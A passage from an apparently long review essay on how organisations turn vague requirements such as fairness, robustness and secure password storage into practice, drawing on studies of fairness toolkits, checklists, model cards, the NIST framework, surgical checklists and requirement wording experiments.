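Choosing a metric can also commit a team to a remedy its members would rather not defend. Engineers can close a gap between groups by setting a different threshold for each group or by flipping some of the model's decisions afterward. Balayn and colleagues note that separate thresholds amount to direct discrimination, and one participant doubted that a company could publicly admit to altering its outputs this way. An engineer who picks a metric because a tutorial used it may not learn of these problems until a lawyer reviews the code.

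Data scientists have made a similar mistake with interpretability tools, which show how a model's inputs affect its predictions. In their 2026 review, Deng and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists over-trusted charts they did not fully understand and wrongly explained away suspicious behaviour by the model. For example, a chart for the X-ray reader might show that one corner of the image strongly affects the diagnosis, probably because scanners in the intensive care unit print a label there and the model has learned to recognise the ward. A data scientist who assumes that the model is sound might instead come up with a medical reason for the corner to matter. The chart would be accurate, like the metrics in the hiring report, but the data scientist would be wrong to treat it as a final judgement on the model. Deng and colleagues found the same misreading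 and over-trust in studies published from 2023 to 2025.

### What has changed since 2023

These observations of people using fairness toolkits date from 2022 or earlier. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners in more recent studies often use toolkits in their daily work, and that many say their companies have established procedures for testing fairness. Some specialists have built their own testing pipelines. Teams also look for bias earlier, for instance while deciding what a model should predict.

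The interviews by Boufaied and colleagues are hard to reconcile with the evidence that testing is routine. Their last 14 participants all said they used no formal technique or protocol to promote fairness, and some simply looked over the data. The difference may arise because some of the evidence for routine testing comes from fairness specialists, whereas Boufaied and colleagues deliberately avoided selecting people for their interest in fairness. If so, testing has become normal among specialists and in companies that support it, but remains uncommon elsewhere.

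Wider use of toolkits hasn't removed the misunderstandings. According to Deng and colleagues, interview studies from 2021 to 2025 kept finding practitioners who wanted to use toolkits but did not understand the difference between disparate impact (which the impact ratio measures) and equal opportunity. The hiring model passes only one of these measures, so anyone who confuses them will report the wrong result.

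In the latest of those studies, *Practitioners and Bias in Machine Learning*, Cinca, Costanza and Musolesi (2025) gave 22 practitioners with limited experience of bias a take-home task, exercises and an interview. Participants struggled to choose metrics that suited the context, and relied on their personal views over what the metrics showed. These findings apply to newcomers, not specialists, but newcomers are often given the requirement. *Harmful Impacts of ML* (Balayn, 2025) similarly found persistent misconceptions and no standard practice among developers dealing with the harms of machine learning.

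Cinca and colleagues suggest that tools could combine bias and accuracy in a single score using the harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either part is low. Setting a threshold would be easier with a single score, but someone would still have to choose the measure of bias, and two teams that chose differently could report different scores for the same model under the same name. The hiring model, which has an accuracy of 0.86, would score 0.55 if bias were measured by its impact ratio of 0.4, and 0.92 if it were measured by the ratio of its true positive rates, which is 1.

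### Systems with no single right answer

All the measures in the hiring example assume that the system makes a yes-or-no decision, and most assume that the decision is either right or wrong. The first assumption doesn't fit recommender systems well. A website that ranks job advertisements, for example, doesn't reject anyone. Its engineers could measure how often women see the well-paid jobs, or how often small employers' advertisements appear near the top, but improving one measure may worsen the other. *Fairness Practices in Industry* (2025), a case study of teams that build recommender systems, notes that stakeholders often conflict over which metrics matter most, and that current toolkits may not meet these engineers' needs.

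Generative systems fit both assumptions poorly. Suppose a company has to show that a chatbot for writing job references is "fair". There is no correct letter to compare its output with, so the company can't calculate a true positive rate. It could change the name in a request from John to Maria and compare the length of the two letters, count how often each mentions leadership, or ask people to rate how warm they sound. The letters might be equally long and warm while only John's mentions leadership. The result would also depend on which requests the testers thought of trying.

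Deng and colleagues report that practitioners in studies from 2023 and 2024 struggled to define a "fair output" because the range of possible outputs is vast and it is often unclear which groups they affect. Teams that build conversational systems wanted to assess whole dialogues, but standard fairness libraries offer no way to do this because they were designed for classification. The models in those studies were much weaker than today's, but a better model wouldn't remove the difficulty, since there would still be no single correct reference to compare its outputs against.

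Sometimes a team can avoid the problem by measuring a decision at the end of the process. If the chatbot interviews applicants and recommends whom to hire, the company can calculate selection rates as before. But these rates cover only part of the system. If the chatbot asked women about their children but still recommended men and women at equal rates, the measurement would not reveal it. Like the participants who switched to classification, the team would have replaced its original question with one it could answer using its tools.

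Others start earlier, by working out which harms to look for. Deng and colleagues describe Farsight, a tool that researchers designed with ten industry practitioners to help developers identify possible harms while prototyping an application built on a language model. A developer who has listed a specific harm, such as "asks women about their children", knows what to count.

### A missing measure and a misunderstood one

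Two people can measure fairness differently because the requirement doesn't specify a measure, or because one of them doesn't understand the measure she is using. The studies often find both problems at once, but each needs a different remedy.

When a requirement names no measure, training won't make people agree on one. Two statisticians who fully understand the hiring example could still choose different tests, because one is worried about biased labels and the other about qualified people who miss out. Somebody with the authority to weigh those concerns has to choose the measure and write it into the requirement. The requirement also has to name the groups to compare, since New York's auditors disagreed about those even with a prescribed metric. Participants in the study by Balayn and colleagues said their organisations often set no requirement about harm, which left the choice to whoever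 was building the model.

Naming a measure in the requirement does little for an engineer who thinks a model is fair because it is 80% accurate or because the column for sex was deleted. That engineer needs training or a colleague who can check the work. To find out whether the problem is the engineer's understanding or the requirement, a reviewer can ask which people the measure counts and why it suits this system. An engineer who can't answer needs more than a clearer requirement. The requirement needs rewriting if two engineers both answer well but have chosen different measures. Asking may also prompt engineers to think about their choice, since participants in the study by Balayn and colleagues began to reflect on their metric once the interviewer asked what it meant for a specific use.

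## Filling in checklists, guidebooks and documentation templates

A reviewer can ask an engineer why a fairness measure suits a system, but only on the projects she has time to review. Companies that want every team to consider such questions write them down, usually in a checklist, guidebook or documentation template.

The *AI Fairness Checklist* by Madaio and colleagues covers six stages of a project, from the first idea to monitoring after release. One item at the prototype stage reads "Assess fairness criteria according to fairness criteria definitions", and the team should consider how much deviation is acceptable. The team writes those criteria itself under an earlier item, so two teams can get different results for the same model and both tick the prototype-stage item. Suppose they assess the hiring model that selected 50% of group A and 20% of group B. A team that defined fairness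 as equal true positive rates finds no deviation, while a team that chose the impact ratio gets 0.4 and must decide whether that is acceptable.

The *People + AI Guidebook* (2019), by Google's People + AI Research team (PAIR), contains chapters, worksheets and "patterns", each of which combines advice on one aspect of product design with examples. The pattern *Be accountable for errors*, for instance, advises product teams to "plan for the fact that your AI system will make bad predictions" and suggests explanations, manual controls or customer support as remedies. A team building an AI system to read X-rays would still have to decide how many missed tumours it could tolerate, and whether letting a radiologist overrule the system is a sufficient safeguard.

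A model card is a short description of a model for its potential users, with sections on training, evaluation, uses and limitations. In the limitations section of one card for a medical model, the developer warned that it "should not be considered a clinical diagnostic tool". The warning is useful, but a hospital can't learn from it how often the model is wrong or for which patients. Model cards were inspired partly by nutrition labels, but their writers choose which numbers to give, if any, while food companies have to state fat in grams.

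### A checklist without numbers

Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, developed the fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. They first interviewed 14 people about how their teams dealt with fairness and what they would want from a checklist, with a surgical checklist as an example. Meanwhile, two of the researchers and some colleagues drafted a first version from existing fairness checklists. In 27 workshops, 38 participants then stuck notes on items they wanted to change and coloured dots on those they thought would be especially easy or difficult. Later participants also commented on storyboards of teams using the checklist well or badly.

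Participants wanted the checklist to fit the way they already worked. The researchers therefore organised it by project stage, rather than by ethical principle as in many earlier checklists, and suggested existing meetings where a team could go through the items. Participants also wanted supporting material. One engineer praised privacy templates that came with one or two rows filled in, because the examples showed what an answer should look like. The hardest items to fit into existing work were consulting the people a system affects and monitoring fairness after release. Teams typically monitored revenue and speed at that stage, but not fairness, even if they had tested for it beforehand.

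Some participants worried that the checklist would contain numerical targets, which a team could game without making its system fairer. The researchers left them out and used verbs like "scrutinize" to prompt discussion. They say in the checklist's introduction that completing it does not guarantee fairness.

Leaving out targets is reasonable in a checklist meant to start a conversation, but it makes the completed checklist weak evidence. Although teams have no target to game, a reader can't tell whether a team debated an item for a week or ticked it in a minute. Participants had seen this problem in software security, where people completed a compliance checklist and wrongly concluded that their product was secure. A company could keep the discussion items and require each team to record its chosen tolerance and its reasons, so that a reviewer could dispute them.

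The study establishes what practitioners said they wanted, not whether the checklist works. Nobody built a product with it during the research.

### Turning an item into a task

Madaio and colleagues told users to customize the checklist but didn't explain how. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (Madaio, Chen and colleagues, 2024), they asked 13 practitioners from seven organisations to adapt it to their own projects while thinking aloud. Only three had used it before, so much of the evidence is about what people expected to do.

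Participants expected the checklist to take a lot of work. Someone has to add items for the product's field, such as the rules on medical privacy, and remove those that don't apply. One data science manager set aside part of a half-day kickoff meeting for this. Someone also has to fit the checklist into the team's routine. One participant wanted to add the fairness questions to the existing privacy review because colleagues were tired of reviews. The researchers warn that privacy could then crowd out fairness. Others wanted the items in their project-management software, but it often treats a task as finished once somebody closes it, and a team may need to retest fairness after every change to the model.

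Some items were hard to turn into tasks. One, for example, has teams consider who would gain power from the system and who would lose it. A participant who loved the question expected colleagues to reply, "Well, what do I do about that?" For the X-ray reader, one team might interview radiologists about whether they would feel free to overrule it, while another might discuss the question for five minutes and move on.

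Participants generally expected product or project managers to do the customizing, but they did not know who should decide whether an item was complete. One wanted an adviser with the training to spot gaps in the answers and the authority to approve them. Without such an adviser, the team that interprets an item also judges whether it has met that interpretation.

Adapting the checklist did have a benefit. The manager who held the kickoff sessions said his team could refer back to them later, for example when somebody asked why a model's data included race, because the team had already agreed that it needed race to measure unequal effects. A similar conversation might have helped the toolkit users who deleted sensitive attributes because they believed this made a model fair.

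But customizing a form can spread mistakes. Madaio and colleagues cite a team that adapted a documentation template for one dataset, then reused it for another that seemed similar. The adapted template lacked sections that turned out to be highly relevant to the second dataset. Two teams that customize the same checklist may also end up with different versions, and each can truthfully report that it followed the checklist.

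### How teams used Google's guidebook

Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines*, interviewed 31 users of the People + AI Guidebook from 23 product teams in 14 organisations. Participants used the guidebook to design products, especially to plan explanations and ways for users to correct the system. The researchers had expected to hear mainly about this use, but participants also used the guidebook to teach themselves and colleagues about AI, and to win arguments. A product manager said that without written principles, a debate about a feature came down to personal preference.

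One designer working on medical diagnosis had teammates separately fill in a worksheet on who would use the product, for what, and with what benefit. Their answers differed, and the team then talked until they agreed. This was an informal inter-rater test, and it exposed a disagreement that filling in one worksheet together would probably have hidden.

The guidebook's general terms also caused trouble. One participant compared defining "trust" to defining love, and participants used the word for several different problems: users who didn't understand what a system could do, users who understood but didn't believe it would work, and outputs that were biased or wrong. A team told to "increase trust" could reasonably work on any of these.

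Nearly everyone mentioned the patterns and examples, and several said these made the advice practical. Their main complaint was that the examples came from the wrong field. A designer of diagnostic software wanted examples from medical imaging because medicine in general was too broad. Another pointed out that when a system is unsure what a user meant, a voice assistant should repeat the request back, while a chatbot should offer several options. Eleven of the 23 teams had written their own internal guidelines or resources, often with examples from their products.

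Examples from the right field make guidance less general, but they don't show how much is enough. A researcher on a speech recognition team still wanted to know how others decided what was "good enough" to launch. *RAI Guidelines* (2023) found a similar difficulty when it interviewed ten practitioners at another large technology company before building an interactive tool around 22 guidelines. The practitioners found it hard to picture how well their systems matched the guidelines, so the researchers planned a step for reflecting on this afterwards.

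Yildirim and colleagues recruited only people who had used the guidebook, 16 of them from Google, which also funded the research. Their interviews are good evidence of what willing users do with a guidebook, but can't show how many practitioners ignore it. They also recruited no engineers or data scientists, which may partly explain why few participants used the chapter on data collection and evaluation, although most said they skipped it because they worked with models others had trained.

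### What model cards leave out

Documentation is easier to study at scale because much of it is public. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face as of October 2022. Fewer than half had a model card, but those that did received 90.5% of downloads. Software then searched the 32,111 cards for keywords that indicated each section:

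| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had built a model and left out how well it worked or where it failed. Liang and colleagues found performance figures in only 26.9% of evaluation sections, which would be about 4% of all model cards. The figures tended to cover a whole test set, so a reader could not tell whether a model did worse for women or older people.

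Many of these models were probably experiments or hobby projects whose owners had no duty to document anything, so the percentages don't show how companies document their products. The most downloaded models are a better guide, and more than half of their cards had no evaluation section.

Lack of time is only part of the explanation. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models with little or no documentation, taking about 40 minutes for each. (Downloads of these models then rose moderately compared with similar models whose cards the researchers did not change.) Forty minutes may be enough to write down what somebody already knows about a model, but not to plan and run the blurred-image test on an X-ray reader, so a blank evaluation section may mean that nobody did the evaluation.

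Automation helps where a computer can produce the answer. About 85% of the environmental impact sections came from tools that trained the model and wrote part of its card, including the carbon emissions figure. A tool could insert accuracy figures in the same way, but it could not decide which failures would matter to a hospital.

Completed documentation can affect what engineers notice. Boyd (2021), in *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*, gave 23 participants a dataset with deliberate ethical problems and asked them to think aloud as they used it. The eleven who also received a datasheet, a document describing how and why the data was collected, raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the other twelve. This is rare experimental evidence that documentation helps, but the sample was small and the participants read a complete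 datasheet rather than writing one. The benefit depends on someone first filling in the sections that Liang and colleagues most often found missing.

More recent studies suggest that companies take this work more seriously. In their 2026 review, Deng and colleagues report that documentation has become more standardised, that designated staff often do the work, and that its quality now counts in some practitioners' performance reviews. But studies from 2023 to 2025 found that teams in the same company followed different standards, that nobody was clearly responsible for the documents, and that models changed faster than people could update the documents. Templates concentrate on the finished model's outputs, so researchers also want documentation to cover early choices, such as what problem the model should solve and which data to use.

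A few researchers have designed templates for particular purposes. Deng and colleagues describe an impact assessment template that Bogucka and colleagues created in 2024 with developers and compliance specialists. Users praised it for matching the AI Act's requirements and being practical within their existing processes. Of the 161 studies in the review, 19 proposed something tailored to a particular application, field or stage of development.

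### Adapting the NIST framework

Risk frameworks cover the whole organisation rather than one model or dataset. The best-known American one is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published in 2023 for voluntary use. It groups the work into four functions, each divided into more specific outcomes. For the X-ray supplier, they might work like this:

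- Govern: management decides who is responsible for risk and who can stop a release.
- Map: the team describes where hospitals will use the system and what could go wrong, such as a new make of scanner.
- Measure: testers choose methods for assessing those risks and record the results.
- Manage: the company decides which risks to reduce, which to accept, and how to respond if the system fails in use.

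Governing continues throughout, and a team may return to mapping when testing reveals a new danger. These functions correspond fairly well to the decisions needed to put "robust" into practice, but NIST doesn't make those decisions. One outcome under "map" is that the organisation has determined and documented its own risk tolerance, and NIST explicitly does not prescribe one. So a supplier that tolerates a two-point fall in accuracy and a competitor that tolerates a five-point fall can both follow the framework. An outsider could at least compare the two tolerances if the companies disclosed them.

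Deng and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Ryan and colleagues and by Schor and colleagues, in which practitioners were adapting high-level frameworks like NIST's and building them into company processes. Such findings show that firms use the frameworks, not that their products have become safer. Adapting the frameworks is also difficult. Several research teams, including Schor and colleagues, found that many product managers and compliance staff felt unprepared to explain governance goals in a form that engineers could implement. A framework gives a compliance officer a list of outcomes, but she may still need help from an engineer to propose a test and from a doctor to judge whether the result is acceptable.

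### What happened when surgeons used a checklist

None of these studies measured whether teams that filled in the forms released better systems. In surgery, by contrast, researchers have counted deaths and complications before and after hospitals introduced a checklist. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items, which staff go through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room.

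*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared about 3,700 operations before a checklist was introduced with about 4,000 afterwards, in eight hospitals in eight countries. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) covered more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, comparing the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with the three months after. The province had made hospitals report publicly on their use of checklists.

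| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals: deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Eight hospitals: complications | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Ontario: deaths (adjusted) | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Ontario: complications (adjusted) | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Both decreases were statistically significant in the eight hospitals, but neither was in Ontario. The checklist may still have had a modest benefit in Ontario, since the 95% confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. A near-halving like the one in 2009 is not plausible.

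One explanation is that Ontario's staff didn't really use the checklist. Hospitals reported very high compliance, but a nurse can tick every box even if nobody discussed anything during the operation. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, favoured this explanation in a commentary published with the study. The eight hospitals, by contrast, had chosen to take part, and local teams introduced the checklist and trained the staff. Research on other checklists makes Leape's explanation plausible. Madaio and colleagues describe how airline pilots skipped or bundled items that seemed redundant, and so missed critical actions.

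The 2009 study may also have overstated the benefit. It had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so other improvements could have contributed, and staff may have taken more care because they knew researchers were watching. Ontario's hospitals also had less room to improve, since their death rate was already less than half that of the eight hospitals. More than one of these explanations could be true, and the two studies can't show how much each contributed.

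Vague wording is unlikely to explain why Ontario hospitals reported near-perfect compliance with surgical checklists but saw little or no measurable benefit. The checklist items are mostly concrete, such as whether the patient has received antibiotics within the last hour, and two observers would usually agree on the answer. A company therefore has little reason to expect much from a completed form whose items use vaguer words such as "scrutinize".

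Madaio and colleagues suggest that structural engineering is a closer parallel to AI than surgery is. Its checklists are meant to ensure that the right people have met and discussed risks, many of which nobody could have listed in advance. There is little research on whether these checklists work, perhaps because building projects take so long and seldom repeat the same procedure.

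## Building to the requirement: what experiments show

To find out whether wording changes what systems people build, researchers have to give similar people the same task with different instructions and compare the results. Few have done this with AI systems. Most experiments come from general software engineering, and several concern one small task, storing website users' passwords.

The task suits experiments because experts largely agree on how to do it. A site shouldn't keep the passwords themselves, since a thief who copied its database could then log in as any user. It should run each password through a hash function, a calculation that is impractical to reverse, and keep only the result. When a user logs in, the site hashes what she typed and compares the result with the stored one. A careful programmer also adds a random value (a "salt") to each password, so that two users with the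 same password have different hashes, and repeats the calculation thousands of times to slow down an attacker who is guessing. The registration page looks the same to users whether the programmer does all of this or none of it.

### One instruction in the task description

For *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues gave 20 computer science students a working day to program the registration page of a social network. They told ten students to store the passwords securely. They told the other ten that the study was about how usable Java frameworks are, and didn't mention security. Half of each group used Spring, a framework with ready-made functions for storing passwords, and half used JavaServer Faces (JSF), which has none.

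The researchers scored each program out of 7, with points for a hash, a random salt, enough repetitions and so on. They counted a score of 6 as industry best practice.

| | Told to store passwords securely | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | 4 of 5 hashed them, 3 reached best practice | 0 of 5 hashed them |
| JSF | 3 of 5 hashed them, 1 reached best practice | 0 of 5 hashed them |

Ignorance doesn't explain the results in the right-hand column. In interviews afterwards, all five Spring users in that column could explain how hashing works, and Spring would have done the hashing for them. One student who had received the instruction couldn't explain hashing but scored 6 by using Spring's function, although his page didn't work. Eight of the ten students without the instruction said that they hadn't been asked for security, or that they hadn't known it was a requirement. During a trial run,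 some students went back and protected the passwords after a question about them in the final questionnaire.

The instruction got most students to try, but "securely" left them to decide what to do. One used MD5, an old hash function that computers can now calculate extremely quickly, and was sure it was safe. All three students who scored zero despite the instruction had set rules for how long a password could be, which some participants thought was part of storing passwords securely. (One of the three had a simpler explanation for leaving the passwords in plain text: "I'm lazy.")

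### Freelancers who thought the company was real

The students knew that nobody would ever trust their site with a password. In this study and a follow-up, 28 of 40 students did not produce a secure solution, and 15 of them said they would have done so for a real employer. To test that claim, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, posed as a start-up that had lost its developer. They hired 43 freelancers online to finish a photo-sharing site, for 100 or 200 euros each. The job description told 21 of them to store passwords securely and did not mention security to the other 22, one of whom the researchers later excluded because he suspected a study. The freelancers' first submissions contained the following:

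| Passwords in the first submission | Told to store them securely (21) | Not told (21) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3 | 14 |
| An encoding or reversible encryption | 5 | 3 |
| Hashed, but below best practice | 8 | 2 |
| Hashed, at best practice | 5 | 2 |

The researchers counted any hashing as secure, and by that measure 13 submissions were secure with the instruction and 4 without it. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.03 after correcting for several tests). Only a third of the freelancers who weren't given the instruction tried to protect the passwords, whereas most would have protected them if the students' excuse had been right.

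Eight freelancers, five in their first version and three in a later one, used Base64, an encoding that writes data in ordinary characters so that other software can handle it. It turns "password" into "cGFzc3dvcmQ=", which anyone can reverse without a key. One of the eight assured the client that it was "very tough to decrypt". The engineers who deleted the column for sex and believed their model was now fair made a similar mistake. Both groups made a visible change that sounded relevant but didn't fix the problem.

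The comparison between the two groups is weakened by the fact that freelancers read the task before accepting it. At the lower fee, 11 of 31 accepted when the description asked for security and 12 of 18 when it didn't. People who knew little about security may have turned down the version that asked for it, leaving a more capable group. But the researchers also went back to the 18 freelancers who had submitted plain text (including the one they excluded) and asked them to store the passwords securely. Twelve then hashed them, so a short request changed what most of these same people built. The median time to make the change was about three hours.

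These results also suggest that interviews and surveys, which make up most of the research on AI practitioners, may not accurately reflect what practitioners do. In the final questionnaire, 30 freelancers said that they store passwords securely even without being told to, but 14 of them had first submitted an insecure solution.

Both experiments compared a vague requirement with no requirement. Neither included a third group with exact instructions, such as which hash function to use, so they can't show how much precision would have added. The freelancer study gives a hint that it would have helped. Five freelancers asked which hash function to use, and the researchers followed a script that told them to recommend whatever the freelancer would use. None of the five scored above 2. Every freelancer who chose bcrypt, whose standard software automatically adds the salt and repeats the calculation,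 scored 6. A client who had answered "bcrypt" would probably have got better code from those five.

Specific advice did help in an experiment by Gorski and colleagues, described by Naiakshina and colleagues. The programming library itself warned developers when their code was insecure and told them what to do instead, and 73% of those who received the warning improved their code.

Based on these experiments, an AI company should state a safety requirement in the task itself, even when it seems too obvious to mention. Balayn and colleagues similarly saw that practitioners new to fairness didn't naturally consider it until they had been taught a toolkit. The findings about the quality of the result are harder to apply to fairness. Developers asked for security could look up a method, while an engineer who looks up "fair" will find dozens of conflicting measures. Asking for fairness may therefore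 produce as many attempts as asking for security did, with even less agreement among them.

### Having developers write the specification

A company that doesn't know enough to write a precise requirement could ask its developers to write one before they start. Hallett, Patnaik and colleagues (2021), in *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen*, tested this with 138 developers from an online recruitment platform. Each had to write code, or an informal sketch of code, to store a password. The researchers asked 61 of them to write a specification first, in any form they liked, and let the other 77 start coding straight away. The researchers did not mention security in the task description.

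On the same seven-point scale, developers asked for a specification averaged 1.03 points and the others 0.47. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.024) but small. Of the developers asked for a specification, 56% still scored zero, compared with 66% of the others. Only two of the 138 developers reached best practice, both in the specification group. Scores may have been low partly because a sketch can leave out details. For example, some developers wrote only that they would "hash" the password, so they couldn't earn points for a suitable hash length.

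Even the small benefit is uncertain. Of the 77 developers who started coding straight away, 43 later said that they had made a plan. When Hallett and colleagues compared everyone who reported a plan with the 34 who didn't, the difference was no longer significant (*p* = 0.061). The researchers suspect that some of the 43 invented their plan when asked.

A specification can only contain what its author knows or thinks to look up. One developer claimed to have built authentication systems for clients "hundreds of times" and scored 3. Fifteen others misunderstood the task and checked whether the password contained a suitable mix of characters. Asking about attackers may work better than asking for a plan, at least for some people. One developer stored the password in plain text and scored zero. But when the researchers asked which threats the developer had considered, the developer described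 salted hashing well enough to have earned at least 3 points.

AI teams often have to write their own specifications. The fairness checklist by Madaio and colleagues, for instance, has each team define its own fairness criteria. The password results suggest that a team without the relevant expertise will write weaker criteria. If so, the company should have an expert help write them, or at least review them before the team starts building.

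The same study is also an example of a requirement that is easy to judge but hard to meet. Two of the researchers separately scored all 138 solutions and agreed almost perfectly (Cohen's kappa of 0.94), so the scoring list would make a testable requirement, even though hardly anyone met it. But the developers never saw the list. They might have scored much higher if they had been given it with the task, so the study isn't evidence that developers can't follow precise instructions.

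A precise list still contains choices that people can dispute. In the 2017 experiment, one student repeated the hash calculation 1,000 times. The US standards agency NIST had earlier recommended at least that many, but by the time of the study its draft guidance called for 10,000. The researchers therefore gave him half a point instead of a full one. He scored 5.5, just short of best practice, which he would have reached under the older figure. Two assessors using the current list would agree on his score, but someone must be responsible for keeping the list up to date.

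### Pronouns and passive sentences

Other researchers have changed a requirement's grammar while keeping its content the same. Guides to writing requirements commonly advise against the passive voice because it can hide who has to act. "The system shall obtain all transaction details" names the system, while "All transaction details shall be obtained" doesn't.

Femmer, Kučera and Vetrò (2014) gave 15 students seven requirements each. Seven students read them in the active voice and eight in the passive. For every requirement, the students drew a domain model, a diagram developers use to plan software that shows the people and things involved and the relationships between them. Students who read passive sentences left out an average of 7.88 relationships over the seven diagrams, compared with 4.14 for those who read active sentences (*p* = 0.02). The groups did not differ significantly in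 how many actors they left out, although people usually object to the passive because the actor is missing.

The result looked weaker when *A Second Look at the Impact of Passive Voice Requirements* (Frattini, Fucci and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the data. With so few students, one group could have contained better modellers. Also, a student who forgets an object can't draw its relationships, so one mistake may count as several. The reanalysis allowed for both problems and used Bayesian statistics, which express an effect as a range of more and less likely values. The effect of passive voice was then too uncertain to count as significant.

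*Applying Bayesian Data Analysis for Causal Inference about Requirements Quality* (Frattini, Fucci and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment by the same research group. Each of the 25 participants, who came from industry and universities, drew diagrams for four single-sentence requirements. One sentence was clear, one was passive, one contained an ambiguous pronoun and one had both defects. In the sentence where the pronoun was the only defect, a data processing unit stores data for scientific evaluation, and "it" has to comply with certain principles of data storage. "It" could be the unit, the data or the evaluation.

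The results are estimates of how a diagram drawn from a defective sentence would compare with one drawn from a clear sentence. The figures for passive sentences come from *Replications, Revisions, and Reanalyses* (Frattini, Fischbach and colleagues, 2024), a later summary of this research.

| Defect and mistake | More mistakes | Fewer | Same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive, relationships missing (15 students) | 34% | 17% | 48% |
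| Passive, relationships missing (25 participants) | 45% | 25% | 30% |
| Pronoun, relationships missing (25 participants) | 51% | 20% | 29% |
| Pronoun, relationships wrong (25 participants) | 45% | 5% | 50% |

The first two columns need to be compared with each other, because some diagrams would contain more mistakes than others even if the wording had no effect. With passive sentences, diagrams had more missing relationships about twice as often as they had fewer. With ambiguous pronouns, they had more wrong relationships almost nine times as often as they had fewer. The passive had practically no effect on wrong relationships (more in 11.5% of cases and fewer in 10.5%), and adding it to an ambiguous pronoun did no further harm. Frattini and colleagues therefore advise companies to look for ambiguous pronouns and not to spend effort on the passive.

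The experiment used only four sentences, so some of the effect may come from those sentences rather than from their grammar. But an earlier experiment makes the pronoun result more believable. According to Frattini and colleagues, Kamsties and colleagues found in 2005 that students who translated requirements into a formal notation misread 20% to 37% of the ambiguous pronouns.

A misread pronoun could easily affect how people test a safety requirement. In the policy "The filter screens the model's answers, and it must be robust," the word "it" could mean the filter or the model. One tester might try to get dangerous requests past the filter, while another switches the filter off and tests the model alone. Replacing "it" with "the filter" is easy and removes that difference, though "robust" remains vague.

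The advice to ignore the passive may not apply as well to safety requirements. In the example about transaction details, a reader can guess that the missing actor is the system. But if a company's policy says that "dangerous capabilities shall be assessed before release", the assessor could be the team that built the model, a separate safety team or an outside organisation, and the choice may affect the result.

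### Codes of ethics and reminders about bias

An organisation can refer its engineers to general principles instead of stating a requirement for each task. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 short scenarios. They told some participants to consider the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics when deciding. The instruction had no observable effect on the answers.

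Developers instructed to "store the passwords securely" knew which part of their task needed attention. Participants instructed to consider a code had to work out which principle applied and what it demanded, which may be why the instruction changed nothing. They may also have known the principles already, or they may have answered the scenarios the same way without the code. Since nobody had to build anything, the experiment can't rule out an effect on real work, but it gives a company little reason to expect much from circulating a code.

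*Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports the most relevant experiment for AI. About 400 AI engineers each built a model to predict people's mathematical ability. The researchers randomly varied the training data, the engineers' incentives, and whether the engineers received reminders about bias or technical advice on dealing with it. They then checked the models' predictions for about 20,000 people whose real scores they knew.

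Biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions. Better data helped directly, but about a third of its benefit came from engineers putting in more effort and responding more to incentives when they had good data. A company that rewrites its fairness policy but leaves its engineers with the same poor data therefore neglects the larger cause of bias. This is also a reason for a requirement to cover the data as well as the finished model. The X-ray supplier, for instance, could require images from every make of scanner its customers use.

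### When people can simply ask

Participants in the grammar experiments worked from isolated sentences. Engineers on a real project usually have the rest of the document and can often talk to its author, and studies of real projects found much less harm. *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements* (De Bruijn and Dekkers, 2010) and *Requirement Ambiguity Not as Important as Expected* (Philippo and colleagues, 2013) both found that ambiguous requirements caused few of the problems in the projects they covered. Frattini and colleagues, whose own results point the other way, acknowledge that both studies found a negligible effect on later work. They also cite Krisch and Houdek's 2015 study of the car industry, in which experts judged most passive requirements unproblematic because the surrounding text supplied what was missing.

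This is probably because people talk to each other. A developer who isn't sure what "it" means asks the analyst who wrote the sentence. If she guesses instead and gets it wrong, a tester who read it differently may report a fault, or the customer may object when he sees a demonstration. Experience helps too, since someone who has built three similar systems can often tell which reading makes sense. Rewriting every sentence in advance could easily take more work than these conversations. If the X-ray team meets a radiologist every week, a short, imperfect requirement may be more useful to them than ten pages of definitions.

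This is good evidence against treating every ambiguous sentence as a danger, but a count of known problems leaves out misunderstandings that nobody has discovered. The freelancers who stored passwords in plain text mostly delivered pages that an ordinary customer would have thought worked. A customer who never looked at the database might have learned of the problem only after a theft. Likewise, a model that fails on a new make of scanner could pass every demonstration at a hospital that uses the old one.

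Talking to the person who wrote a requirement also helps less when the requirement is vague. If a developer asks how much accuracy a "robust" system can lose, the writer may never have thought about it. They can still agree on a figure, but they should write it down for the people who test the system later.

Sometimes the reader of a requirement can't reach its author in time. One freelancer whose task didn't mention security messaged the researchers when it was night in their time zone to ask whether to store the passwords securely. He submitted a plain-text version before they could reply. Companies that have to comply with a law are in a worse position because they can't ask the legislature what it meant and may wait years for official guidance or a court ruling.

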